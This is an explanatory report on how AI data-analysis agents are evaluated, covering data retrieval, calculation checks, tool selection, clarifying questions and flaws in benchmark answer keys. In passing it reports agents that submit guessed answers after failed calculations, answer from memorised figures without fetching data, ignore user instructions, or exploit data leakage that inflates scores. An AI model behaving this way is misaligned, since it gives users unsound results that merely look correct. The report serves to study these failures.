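# How AI data-analysis agents are evaluated: data retrieval, tool choice, clarifying questions and final answers

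## What does an analysis agent do, and what can be graded?

An analysis agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions about data. A chatbot without tools can only reply to text with text, but an agent can also list the tables in a company's database, fetch rows, run calculations, read the results and choose its next step. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, similarly defines a data agent as one that works through several steps, where a later step can depend on the result of an earlier one. Commercial versions already work inside spreadsheets and on data platforms such as Snowflake and Databricks.

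Anyone who builds or buys an agent needs to know how often its answers are right and, when they are wrong, where the work went wrong. The usual tool is a benchmark, or evaluation suite, which is a collection of tasks, each with data, a request and a scoring rule. Scoring is the hard part because a bad analysis rarely crashes. Zhou and colleagues call a run a "silent failure" if it ends without an error message but gives a wrong or incomplete result.

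### One run, from request to answer

The example used from here on is invented. A sales manager asks an agent, "How did sales in the northern region change last year?" "Last year" may mean the calendar year or the company's fiscal year, and "sales" may be gross or net of returns. Net sales for the fiscal year rose 10%, from 4.0 million to 4.4 million, but gross sales for the calendar year fell 4%, from 5.0 million to 4.8 million. The agent could therefore correctly report either a rise or a fall from the same database.

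The agent has eight tools, which are functions that it may call. The list of them, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each, is the tool catalogue:

- `list_tables` and `describe_table` show what data exist and what the columns hold.
- `query_database` fetches rows, and `run_python` executes code.
- `make_chart` draws a graph.
- `search_web` and `fetch_exchange_rates` bring in information from outside the company.
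- `ask_user` sends the manager a question and waits for the reply.

The model itself cannot run anything. It writes a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the values to give it, and the software around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result as text. The harness also supplies the model's instructions and the catalogue. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that gives every run its own isolated computing environment, where the agent can read the data files but not change them, and variables from one step remain available in the next. A weak harness can make a good model perform badly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the company that makes the Claude models, therefore treats any score for "an agent" as a score for the model and the harness together.

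In a good run, the agent might first call `list_tables` and find one table of orders and another of returns. It calls `describe_table` on both. The columns would support either kind of year and either kind of sales, so the agent can't tell from the database which the manager meant. It calls `ask_user` with a clarifying question about whether she means the fiscal or calendar year, and sales before or after returns. The run stops until she answers, which makes this a human-in-the-loop pause. The manager replies that she means the fiscal year, net of returns. The agent queries the database for monthly totals and uses Python to compute (4.4 − 4.0) / 4.0 = 0.10. It notices that one month has no rows. Its final answer is that net sales in the northern region rose by 10% last fiscal year, from 4.0 million to 4.4 million, and that one month's data are missing.

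The trajectory is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call and result, and the final answer. Zhou and colleagues write it as a sequence, (a₁, o₁, D₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ), R, where aᵢ is the action at step i, oᵢ is what the agent observes, Dᵢ is the state of the data after the action, and R is the final result. In the example, a₁ is the call to `list_tables` and o₁ is the list of names. D never changes, because this agent only reads the data. If it had deleted orders that it took for duplicates at step 3, every later step would have used the altered table, and a wrong deletion would have affected the answer even if the agent made no further mistakes.

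### Five things to grade

An evaluator can look at five things in the run, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

| What to grade | What the good run contains | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data fetched | Orders and returns for the northern region in both fiscal years | The query leaves out the returns table |
| Analysis | The agent subtracts returns and divides the change by the earlier year's total: 10% | It divides by the later year's total and gets 9.1% |
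| Tools | The database tools, Python and `ask_user` | It searches the web for the company's sales figures |
| Question | One question, before the query, that covers both the period and the definition | It assumes calendar year and gross sales, and reports a fall of 4% |
| Final answer | The change, both totals, the period and definition, and the missing month | It writes "Sales rose 10%" and stops |

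The five depend on one another. An agent that doesn't ask which year the user means may write an otherwise correct query for the wrong year. Another agent may ask and then make an arithmetic mistake. Both give a wrong answer, and an evaluator who sees only that answer cannot tell which mistake caused it.

### Outcome grading and process grading

In outcome grading, evaluators assess only the final answer, usually by comparing it with a reference answer they consider correct. In process grading, they assess the steps in the trajectory.

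For many agents, the outcome is separate from their final message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. An analysis agent often leaves no such record, so its answer is the outcome, and the evaluator can only compare it with a reference answer.

*Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of automatic grading for a data-analysis system, divides that comparison into three questions: whether a run produces a single value that a grader can score, whether the grader marks that value as a match, and whether the value actually matches when a person checks it. If the sales agent writes "Sales grew healthily," there is no value to score. If it writes "0.10" and a strict grader accepts only "10%", the grader marks a correct answer as wrong.

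The more serious weakness of outcome grading is that it rewards lucky guesses. Imagine a second agent that receives the manager's request, asks nothing and sends a query that times out. It then writes that sales rose by about 10%, a believable figure for a healthy company. The reference answer is 10%, so the agent passes, even though it fetched no data, computed nothing and didn't know which year the manager meant. A process grader would fail it. A third agent is harder to judge. It assumes, without asking or saying so, that the manager means the fiscal year and net sales, then does everything else properly. Its data and analysis deserve full marks, but it interpreted the request correctly only by chance. If the manager had meant the calendar year and gross sales, the agent would have reported a 10% rise when sales had fallen by 4%.

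Agents do sometimes guess as the second agent did. In one failure that Nie and colleagues collected, an agent had to find the gene with the highest score on a certain formula. The calculation timed out, and the agent submitted the first gene on its list. That guess was wrong, so it failed outcome grading.

Nie and colleagues also measured how accurately agents answer questions from three benchmarks when the data files are withheld. On DAEval, a set of short questions about data tables, accuracy dropped by 86.8%, which is roughly what one would hope for. It dropped by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench, which combines 264 tasks drawn from published studies with 903 synthetic ones, and by only 40.5% on QRData, a set of statistical and causal questions. Memory does not explain all the remaining correct answers. Some QRData questions are multiple choice, and one asks whether a variable named "smoke"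 is numerical or categorical, which is clear from the name. Another asks which group of patients more often became free of pain after acupuncture. The agent looked for the data file, found none, recognised a textbook example and typed in the figures it remembered, which were 10 of 43 patients in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group. It computed 23.26% and 4.35% and gave the right answer. A process grader who checked only that the agent had calculated and compared two percentages would also have passed this run. To detect that the agent had used remembered figures, the grader has to check whether the 10 and the 43 came from data that the agent fetched.

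Outcome grading can also fail an agent whose reasoning many analysts would defend. In one DAEval task, the agent must find which variable in a table of countries has the strongest correlation with the happiness score. The reference answer is the happiness rank. One agent excluded the rank because it derives from the score, and answered with GDP per capita. Nie and colleagues count this as a failure to follow instructions, since the agent was told to use all other numerical variables. That is fair, but an agent that miscalculated the correlation would get the same grade, and only the trajectory shows which error was made.

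Some suites grade nearly every step an agent takes. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, notes that benchmarks for tool use typically include the correct sequence of tools and the expected inputs, which allows fine-grained scoring. But Anthropic advises against checking that an agent took particular steps in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. For example, an agent that subtracts returns in the database query instead of using Python has done nothing wrong. Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025) also object in *Measuring Data Science Automation* that step-by-step scoring tends to treat human methods as the standard, and so gives no credit for better ones.

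These objections apply more to requiring a fixed sequence of steps than to grading the process at all. BLADE, one of the suites in the survey by Testini and colleagues, checks the agent's choice of variables, transformations and statistical model against several expert solutions, so more than one approach can earn credit. Anthropic's guide itself recommends checking that retrieved sources support each claim a research agent makes. A similar check seems necessary for data analysis. Thorough tests can show whether code works, but an answer of "10%" reads the same whether the agent got it from a query or made it up.

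### From closed answers to reports and dialogue

Early tests in this field graded code. DS-1000, from 2023, has 1,000 programming problems taken from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and test cases check the short piece of code that the model writes for each one. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) presented *InfiAgent-DABench* as the first benchmark for data-analysis agents. Its question set, DAEval, has 257 questions about 52 data files. To answer them, the agent plans, writes code, runs it, reads the output and draws a conclusion.

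Hu and colleagues began with open-ended questions, which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote from descriptions of the files. The answers were hard to grade, and GPT-4's grading agreed with human experts only 67% of the time. So they had GPT-4 add constraints to each question until only one answer was possible, and a fixed answer format. In one question, the agent must find the correlation between family size and fare in a passenger table. The constraints specify how to compute family size and rule out further data cleaning. The code prints 0.2051…, a second model puts the agent's reply into the required form, `@correlation_coefficient[0.21]`, and a simple text match compares it with the label.

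The reference answers came from OpenAI's data-analysis product. Hu and colleagues asked it each question three times and kept an answer only if all three responses matched. Human experts then reviewed the files, questions and labels, and 85% of the samples passed. Some faults remained after this review. For example, Nie and colleagues later found a question that requires both a yes-or-no verdict and a p-value, but its reference answer includes only the verdict.

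In this format, the manager's request would become something like: "Compute the percentage change in net sales for the northern region between the last two fiscal years. Subtract returns. Ignore missing months. Answer as `@change[value]`." A program can grade the answer instantly. But the constraints already include the answers to everything the agent should have asked, and an agent that mentions the missing month gets no credit for it. The closed format therefore tests how the agent handles the data and the analysis, but not whether it asks clarifying questions or how well it writes most of the final answer.

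DAEval also got easier for newer models. GPT-4 had the best result in 2024, at 78.99%. On the cleaned version that Nie and colleagues published in January 2026, the larger models scored between 82% and 93%. Harder closed questions restored some of the difficulty for a time. For instance, DABStep has financial questions that take several steps across several files. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, scored 83% on its easy part and 37% on its hard part.

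Other suites grade open-ended analyses instead of a single answer. According to Testini and colleagues, InsightBench has 475 findings hidden in 100 synthetic datasets, and the agent gets a loose goal, such as analysing trends in incidents. A language model then judges how many of the findings the agent's report recovers. DAComp scores analyses against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

Researchers have paid less attention to dialogue. CoSQL, a 2019 database benchmark, included ambiguous questions that the system had to recognise, but it tested one reply at a time. Of the 19 agent suites that Testini and colleagues list, three let the agent work with a user played by a language model. One of these, BiasBenchmark, rates how well the agent communicates with that user, including its clarifying questions. Another, Tapilot-Crossing, lets the agent ask questions but scores only the work it produces.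 *ConDABench* (2025) has since added another interactive test.

The gap matters because developers now claim that their systems cover the whole job. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, sort 45 of these systems into six stages of data science. The first stage includes understanding what the business needs, such as what the manager means by "sales", and Testini and colleagues found that few agent evaluations cover it. A year later, Zhou and colleagues still list "missing clarification" among the field's open problems, because agents tend to choose the most likely reading of a phrase like "regional performance" and proceed without asking.

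*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) presents a benchmark in which every query still has exactly one correct answer. The queries span several databases at once, across four database systems. Having a single correct answer allows fully automatic scoring but excludes open-ended questions.

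## Did the agent fetch the right data and analyse it correctly?

An evaluator who wants to know why an answer is wrong can start with the data. In the sales example, the agent had to open the right tables, select the right rows, columns and period, and join the orders to their returns. Joining means matching rows from two tables by a shared value, called a key, which here is the order number. Suppose northern orders came to 4.6 million and 4.9 million in the two fiscal years, and returns to 0.6 million and 0.5 million. The correct net totals are then 4.0 million and 4.4 million. Each mistake below leads to a different answer without causing an error message.

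| Check | Mistake | Totals (millions) | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The agent never opens the returns table | 4.6 → 4.9 | +6.5% |
| Rows | It includes every region | 20.0 → 20.6 | +3.0% |
| Columns | It uses list prices instead of prices paid | 5.2 → 5.7 | +9.6% |
| Period | It uses calendar years | 4.5 → 4.3 | −4.4% |
| Join | It counts some orders twice | 4.2 → 4.9 | +16.7% |

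The join mistake is the least obvious. Suppose a customer places an order for 1,000 and returns two items worth 100 each. The returns table has two rows for that order, so joining it to the orders table produces two rows, each with the full 1,000. Adding them up gives 2,000 − 200 = 1,800 instead of 1,000 − 200 = 800. A join can also miss returns when the keys don't match. If one table stores the order number as `N-1042` and the other as `1042`, the database finds no returns for the order, and the agent counts its full value.

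To automate these checks, evaluators can write a reference query, run it and the agent's query on the same database, and compare the results. Comparing the queries' text would be too strict, because many different queries return the same rows. Suppose the reference query returns 1,000 orders, and the agent's query returns 900 of them plus 300 from other regions. The agent's recall is 900 / 1,000 = 90%, and its precision is 900 / 1,200 = 75%. Low recall means data are missing, and low precision means the agent fetched data it should have left out.

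### Checking the calculation

The simplest check on the analysis passes an agent's number if it differs from the reference answer by no more than a set tolerance. If the reference answer is 10% and the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points, an agent that divides by the wrong year's total and gets 9.1% fails, but the agent that used list prices and got 9.6% passes. A tolerance of 0.1 points would catch that mistake, but no tolerance can catch a wrong method that happens to give exactly the right value.

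The evaluator can also rerun the agent's code on a fresh copy of the data. This exposes figures that the agent made up, but code that reproduces a figure may still be wrong. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes an audit of 96 code repositories produced by AI research agents, which write whole scientific papers. The auditors could reproduce the reported numbers for 33 repositories, but in eight of those, the code did not match what the agent claimed to have done.

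An evaluator can learn more by checking intermediate results, which in the sales example are the monthly totals, the returns for each year and the two net totals. This would catch the list prices, as well as two mistakes that cancel out. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analyses with several stages, includes points where the evidence is invalid and the agent should not rely on it. Based on an expert audit of a sample of reports, it estimates that reports act on invalid evidence at 47% of these points, with an interval from 31% to 61%. The experts also examined 32 cases in which the agent had taken the wrong route. In 17 of them, the report stated a conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence ruled out. In the other 15, the agent left out the invalid figure or found an acceptable substitute. A faulty step therefore doesn't always reach the user, so the evaluator also has to read the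 report to judge how much harm the step does.

### The Data Agent Benchmark

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, by Ma, Shankar and colleagues, introduced the Data Agent Benchmark (DAB) in March 2026. A later version has 104 queries across 17 datasets. Ma and colleagues began by interviewing six companies that were building data agents, and found four recurring difficulties:

- The data for one question sit in several database systems, which may use different query languages.
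- The same item has differently formatted identifiers in different databases.
- The answer lies in free text, so the agent has to extract it before it can filter or count anything.
- The question requires specialist knowledge. For example, an analyst should compute the volatility of a share from prices adjusted for splits and dividends.

Company data are private, so Ma and colleagues took public datasets and made them messier. In a dataset of book reviews, they put the books in one database system and the reviews in another, and changed the identifiers so that `bid_123` in one table is `bref_123` in the other. They also deleted the columns for language, publisher and publication date, and had a language model work those facts into sentences about each book. To find English-language fiction with a perfect average rating, the agent must extract the language from the text, match the identifiers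 and average the ratings. In a dataset of US government spending, a contract's amount may appear as `1500000`, as `1.5M`, in words or as a sum of two smaller amounts. Of the 104 queries, 73% require reconciling identifiers, 84% require extracting values from text, and 62% require specialist knowledge.

Each query has its own short program that checks the reply. The program accepts numbers within a set tolerance, allows small differences in the spelling of some names, and requires every item of a list to appear. It ignores anything else in the reply, so an agent that lists the five correct businesses and ten wrong ones passes. An agent could also answer the sales question with "either +10% or −4%" and pass. Ma and colleagues accepted this weakness because detecting the extra errors would require a person or a model grader.

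Three agents each attempted every query five times. In the table, pass@1 is the share of runs that succeeded, averaged with equal weight for each dataset.

| Model | Harness | pass@1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 57% | $484 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ReAct | 52% | $294 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 48% | $705 |

The best agent reached only 70% even when one success in five runs was enough. Results varied widely between datasets. GPT-5.5 answered every query about stock indices correctly in every run, but no agent solved a query about patents, where dates appear in forms such as "March the 18th, 2019". The agents searched for dates with fixed text patterns, none of which covered every form. OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models by September 2026, so the best agents can probably now score above 57%.

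The agents also received hints about how the data had become messy, but the hints made little difference. Without them, accuracy was 2 points higher for Claude, 1 point higher for GPT-5.5 and 4 points lower for Gemini. Some hints did harm. In one case, an agent had the correct answer but replaced it with a wrong one after reading a hint about corrupted keys that applied to other queries.

To find out why agents failed, Ma and colleagues defined a set of failure types and had GPT-5 label 196 failed runs by type. Among runs that finished with a wrong answer, 57% had a faulty implementation, 31% a faulty plan and 11% the wrong data. A faulty plan would give the wrong answer even if the agent carried it out correctly. For example, an agent that needs the average rating of all reviews in a decade might average each book's ratings and then average those results, so that a book with two reviews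 counts as much as one with two thousand.

The labels are only roughly reliable. A human who checked 30 of them fully agreed with 20 and disagreed with seven. When GPT-5.4 labelled the same runs, it found about as many faulty plans (42%) as faulty implementations (44%). Wrong data was the third most common fault with either model, at 11% and 13%.

"Wrong data" here means only that the agent looked in the wrong table or column. If the agent finds the right column but mistakes part of a book's ISBN for its publication year, that counts as faulty implementation. So does a search for `MALE` that also matches `FEMALE`. A user might reasonably call both of these data errors, because the agent ends up calculating with the wrong values or rows.

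The result also depends on the tasks. *OfficePrism* (2026) tests agents on business operations, where tasks often consist mostly of finding the right record. Its best system failed 101 of 420 tasks. Of the causes of failure found in its answers, 25% were wrong values or records, 24% were extra items and 24% were missing items. Typically, the agent confused two records with similar names or used a slightly wrong filter. DAB's scoring would not detect the extra items. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) has results closer to DAB's, with pass rates of 89% for extracting data and 57% for preparing them for analysis, although many of its extraction tasks may be easy.

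### Grading what the agent knows about the data

An agent can also open the right file and misunderstand its contents. This happens easily with spreadsheets, where one sheet may contain several tables, or a single table may have a separate column for every month. *Walk Before You Run* (Yuan, Ranka and colleagues), a paper for a 2026 workshop on data agents, grades this understanding before any analysis begins. The agent receives the spreadsheet files and describes them in a fixed format, listing the tables, each table's location in the file, the meaning of each column, the keys that link the tables, and some basic statistics.

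A program then pairs the agent's tables with those in a reference description. It calculates how similar two tables are from their columns, number of rows, location and other features, and keeps a pair if the similarity is at least 0.58. Suppose the reference has four tables, and the agent lists five, of which three match. Precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. The program calculates F1 for columns and for links between tables in the same way, then takes a weighted average of the F1 scores and several others. Data-type accuracy has the same weight as each F1, and row-count accuracy has less than half that weight. A model grader also rates the agent's written summary of the data from 0 to 1. If S_raw is the weighted average and q is the rating, the final score is S = S_raw × [1 − 0.3(1 − q)], so a poor summary can lower the score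 by at most 30%. For example, a raw score of 0.80 with a rating of 0.5 becomes 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68.

Yuan and colleagues tested agents on a workbook from a real vitamin D study and 12 tasks from DSBench, a benchmark made from data-analysis competitions. In the vitamin D workbook, the agent has to recognise participants, summer and winter measurements, three readings of each measurement, and rows that contain no data. Agents could generally read the cells, but they had trouble working out which tables the layout represented and how they were connected. Agents given a better description of the data often produced better final answers, if they used the description and checked it against the file. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had already scored 89.9% on DSBench's analysis tasks, against 64.1% for humans, so a high score for final answers can hide these problems. One workbook and 12 tasks chosen for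 their difficult layouts can't show how common the problems are in ordinary spreadsheets. A description like this is also useful outside a test, because someone who knows the data but doesn't write code can correct it before the agent calculates anything.

### How a bad analysis gets a good score

Many data-analysis tasks have no single right number. If the manager wants to predict next month's sales, the evaluator can only measure how close the predictions come to the actual sales. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 25 such tasks, taken from recent notebooks on Kaggle, a website where analysts publish code and compete. In each task, a language model plays the user and gives the agent instructions over several rounds, based on what the notebook's human author decided. The agent succeeds if its final predictions score at least as well as the human's.

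The best agents of the time, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each succeeded on 40% of tasks. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 4%, mostly because it rarely submitted a valid file. Li and colleagues found that Claude often went ahead without following the user's instructions, but their scoring rule doesn't penalise this directly. An agent can ignore the user and still succeed by finding a better model another way, or follow every instruction and fail because its model falls slightly short of the baseline.

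A model's score can also rise because of data leakage, where the model uses information it would not have in practice. Suppose the manager asks for a model that predicts which new orders customers will return. The table of past orders has a refund column, which staff fill in only after a return. Analysts normally test a model on past orders kept out of its training, but those orders have the refund column too. A model that uses this column will look almost perfect in the test but be useless for new orders.

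Leakage seems to be common in agents' work. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a machine-written digest of an October 2026 paper, describes a study of 220 data-science tasks. In the study, most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation. Stronger models and more complex harnesses did not remove the problem, and solutions with leakage tended to report higher accuracy.

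Some forms of leakage raise scores more than others. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), which studied ordinary prediction models rather than agents, measured five forms on eight datasets. The largest effect came from replacing each category with its average outcome, calculated from data that included the part reserved for testing. This added an average of 2.42 points to a measure of how well the model ranks cases, on which guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. Two of the five forms had no significant effect. A two-point gain is small enough to look like a real improvement, and an agent that tries many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one may select a version with leakage.

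A correct-looking number is weak evidence of a sound analysis. Suppose 60 of 100 runs use a sound method, and 90% of the sound runs and 50% of the unsound ones end with the right number. Then 54 sound and 20 unsound runs pass, so passing raises the probability that a run was sound from 60% to only 73% (54/74). A very high score can even lower that probability. If all 40 unsound runs have leakage, and 60% of them reach some very high accuracy compared with 30% of the sound runs, then 24 runs with leakage and 18 sound runs reach it. The probability that a run with that accuracy is sound is then 43% (18/42).

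Even an agent that makes no obvious mistake can find a pattern in noise. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* tested whether the conclusions of OpenAI's Codex agent were stable on 11 real datasets. Six of the datasets did not support a positive conclusion well, even though a single run might reach one. The agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to which conclusions were stable.

Evaluators can check for some of these failures directly. *LeakBench* (2026), a test for agents that predict risks for hospital patients, includes a program that traces where each input to the model came from. An input of unknown origin counts as a failure. One agent passed half of the individual checks at first. After the program identified the inputs that caused the leakage, the agent fixed the problem and passed them all.

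Other flaws in method require judgement, and model graders are only moderately good at finding them. *Tampered ML* (2026) showed models 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiment designs, one original and one with an added flaw, with each pair shown in both orders. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 chose the original both times in about 78–79% of pairs, while the older Opus 4.6 did so in 43%. Random guessing would give 25%. Grading real work is harder, since the grader usually sees one analysis with no sound version to compare it with.

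### Errors in the reference answers

Comparing an agent's answer with a reference answer is reliable only if the reference is right. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked two benchmarks in which a model turns a question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. An AI agent first flagged suspicious questions and reference queries. Experts then checked every flagged case and searched for similar errors by hand. They found errors in 52.8% of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of the 121 questions they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. An earlier audit of BIRD Mini-Dev had found errors in 32.3%.

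In one Spider question about the weather near a given point, the reference query swaps latitude and longitude. In a BIRD question about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, the reference query also counts kindergarten, so an agent that correctly leaves it out risks failing. Jin and Zhu also count ambiguous questions as errors, so their figures do not mean that more than half of the reference answers are false. Ambiguity still makes the score unreliable, because an agent can fail for choosing a reasonable reading that the question's author didn't intend.

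The errors change which agent appears to be best, so a company choosing from BIRD's leaderboard might well choose the wrong one. Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's larger development set and tested 16 agents on the old and new versions. The score of one agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first. Other agents moved by up to nine places. Before the correction, the ranking on the sample had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set, where 1 means an identical order. After the correction, the correlation was 0.32.

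Ma and colleagues took more care with DAB. They calculated the reference answers from the original data before making the data messy, and two authors independently solved every query. When the two disagreed about what a query meant, they reworded it and had another author solve the new version. Ma and colleagues still warn that some queries may be ambiguous.

### What Databricks and OpenAI have published

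Companies that sell data agents have published less about accuracy. In September 2026, Databricks announced a model that searches a company's tables, dashboards and documents on behalf of an agent. Wang, Li and colleagues report in *Adaptive Instructed-Retriever* that the model matched the search quality of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna across seven internal and public benchmarks. It answered in 5.8 seconds on average, less than half the time either of them took. In one example, a search for customers who used or had considered a certain software product, the Databricks model's first ten results contained 75% of the relevant material, against 62% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. These tests measure whether the agent found the right source, which is the first check in the sales example, but not whether it did the subsequent calculation correctly.

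OpenAI has written that finding the right table among the 70,000 datasets on its internal data platform could take longer than the analysis. It built an agent for its own staff and launched a version for customers on 10 September 2026, as part of ChatGPT Work. *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* (Kerner, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no accuracy figure for the product, so a buyer can't tell from its announcement how often the agent's final analysis is right. An OpenAI manager told Kerner that the company compares the agent's results with those of its own internal data tools, but gave no number.

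## Did the agent choose the right tools?

Suppose the sales agent reports that net sales fell by 4.4%. The manager had said that she meant the fiscal year, but the agent used calendar years. An evaluator looking for the mistake in the trajectory can ask four questions about the tool calls:

- Did the agent select a suitable tool? The web is a poor place to look for the company's own sales when `query_database` is available.
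- Did it set the right parameters, meaning the values it passes to the tool, such as a region or a year?
- Did the order work? The agent has to fetch the sales before it can compute a change, but it can describe the orders and returns tables in either order.
- Did it avoid needless calls? Every call takes time and adds text that the model then has to read.

The evaluator's reference trajectory has six calls to five different tools: `list_tables`, `describe_table` for each of the two tables, `ask_user`, `query_database` and `run_python`. The question to the manager counts as a call because `ask_user` is in the tool catalogue. The agent makes the same six calls in the same order, except that it passes the wrong year to `query_database`. It also calls a sixth tool, `search_web`.

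| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match: are the two sets of tools identical? | 6 tools against 5 | 0 |
| Inclusion, or recall: share of the reference tools that the agent used | 5 of 5 tools | 100% |
| Precision: share of the agent's tools that are in the reference | 5 of 6 tools | 83% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.833 × 1 / 1.833 | 91% |
| Parameters: share of the reference calls made with the right values | 5 of 6 calls | 83% |

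Four of the five scores look good, but the answer is wrong because the agent used the wrong year. Exact match is 0 because of the web search, and would still be 0 if the agent had used the right year and answered correctly. Without the search, exact match would rise to 1 even though the answer would still be wrong.

### TRAJECT-Bench

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies most of these measures to general tool use. It has 5,670 queries and uses 1,228 working tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for software services. The tools cover ten areas, such as travel, finance and weather. The researchers removed tools that did the same job as another, so that each step would have one right tool. Some tasks are parallel, with independent calls such as a flight search and a hotel search. Others are sequential, and each call needs the result of the previous one. For example, the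 agent looks up a city, then its hotels, then the details of one hotel.

Each parallel task has a simple wording, which states what the agent should look up, and a hard one, which only implies it. For example, a request for hotels sorted by review score becomes a request for hotels with a "good record". A model grades the final answer by comparing it with the reference answer.

| Model | Exact match, simple | Exact match, hard | Inclusion, hard | Correct answers, hard |
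|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 85% | 45% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82% | 16% | 59% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 | 68% | 14% | 55% | 25% |

On the hard wording, GPT-5 mini answered 38% of the queries correctly but matched the reference tools on only 16%, so it answered at least 22% of the queries correctly without matching the reference tools. It may have found another valid route, made a harmless extra call or answered from memory, all of which count as failures under exact match.

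Exact match also fell as the reference trajectory grew from three tools to ten or more, with the steepest drop between three and five. Scores for Claude 4 and DeepSeek fell least, while those for o4-mini and Kimi K2 dropped sharply beyond seven tools. Some of this decline is expected because exact match requires every tool choice to be correct. An agent that chooses each tool correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get every choice right in 86% of three-tool tasks, 77% of five-tool tasks and 60% of ten-tool tasks.

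He et al. also read failed runs. Some agents confused similar tools, such as the search functions of Spotify and YouTube Music. Others chose a tool by its description without noticing that its parameters did not fit the request. When asked about the airport in Zurich, one agent also fetched a list of every airport code.

### Choosing from a large catalogue

The sales agent has eight tools, but a large company may have thousands. With that many, a common approach is to use a retriever, a search program that compares the request with the tool descriptions and shows the agent only the closest matches. The evaluator then also needs to measure the share of the required tools that the retriever found, because the agent can't choose a tool it isn't shown.

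On TRAJECT-Bench, retrievers that picked 20 tools from the whole collection found 84–88% of the required tools for simply worded requests but only 46–48% for hard ones. Claude 4's exact match on hard requests was 45% when it saw every tool from the right area, but about 1% with retrieval from the whole collection. The retrievers probably relied on similar wording, which an indirect request doesn't provide. Claude 4 reached 47% on hard requests when tools were retrieved again before every step, when the agent had more information about what it needed, compared with 3% when they were retrieved only once at the start.

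Studies from 2026 confirm that long lists of tools cause mistakes. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model given every tool chose the right one 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% of the time from 640. With a catalogue from Alibaba Cloud, the full list became too long for the model's input at 752 tools. The best retrieval method still led to the right choice 81.6% of the time with 3,616 of these tools. However, each test had a single target tool, and an analysis usually needs several.

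*Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) points out that retrieval can also hide something the agent needs later in the task. In the main test of *TRACER* (2026), a retrieval method, GPT-5.4's tool-selection accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher when it saw five of the 128 tools than when it saw all of them, but on a banking test the full list was better by at least 3.4 points. Retrieval also becomes less accurate as catalogues grow. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), which used a small model, the F1 of a standard retrieval method fell from 0.50 with 4,000 tools to 0.42 with 8,000, and every method in the comparison scored lower with 16,000 than with 8,000.

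An agent may choose the wrong tool because the tools are poorly described. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) attributes much of the decline to vague descriptions, which become impossible to tell apart as the list of tools grows. If the sales agent had to choose between `get_sales`, `get_sales_v2` and `sales_report`, and no description mentioned returns, a wrong choice would be weak evidence that the model is bad at choosing tools.

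*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of confusion with real services, including databases, financial data, web search, maps and code. Its 1,000 tasks use 220 tools on 36 servers, which agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. An agent sees only 6 to 37 tools per task, 15 on average. It needs about four of them, and the others are plausible distractors. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents can tell similar tools apart, but hardly tests whether they can search a huge catalogue.

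The best of 20 models, Meta's Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1%. An automated diagnosis assigned one main cause to each failed run. Only 9.0% of failures came from choosing the wrong tool, 6.9% from malformed parameters, 10.5% from using no tool and 10.3% from not recovering after an error. In the remaining 63.3%, the agent misunderstood the task, stopped too early, combined the results wrongly or made another reasoning error. The causes varied by model. OpenAI's o3 Pro called no tool in 40% of its failures. GPT-5.4 stopped too early in 41% of its failures. Its successor, GPT-5.5, did so in only 4%, but more often misunderstood the task or combined the results wrongly. For the stronger agents, choosing tools was no longer the main difficulty, at least with catalogues of this size.

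### When no tool fits

Sometimes the agent should decline to answer. If the manager asks how sales differ by customers' age and no table records ages, the agent should say that the data is missing.

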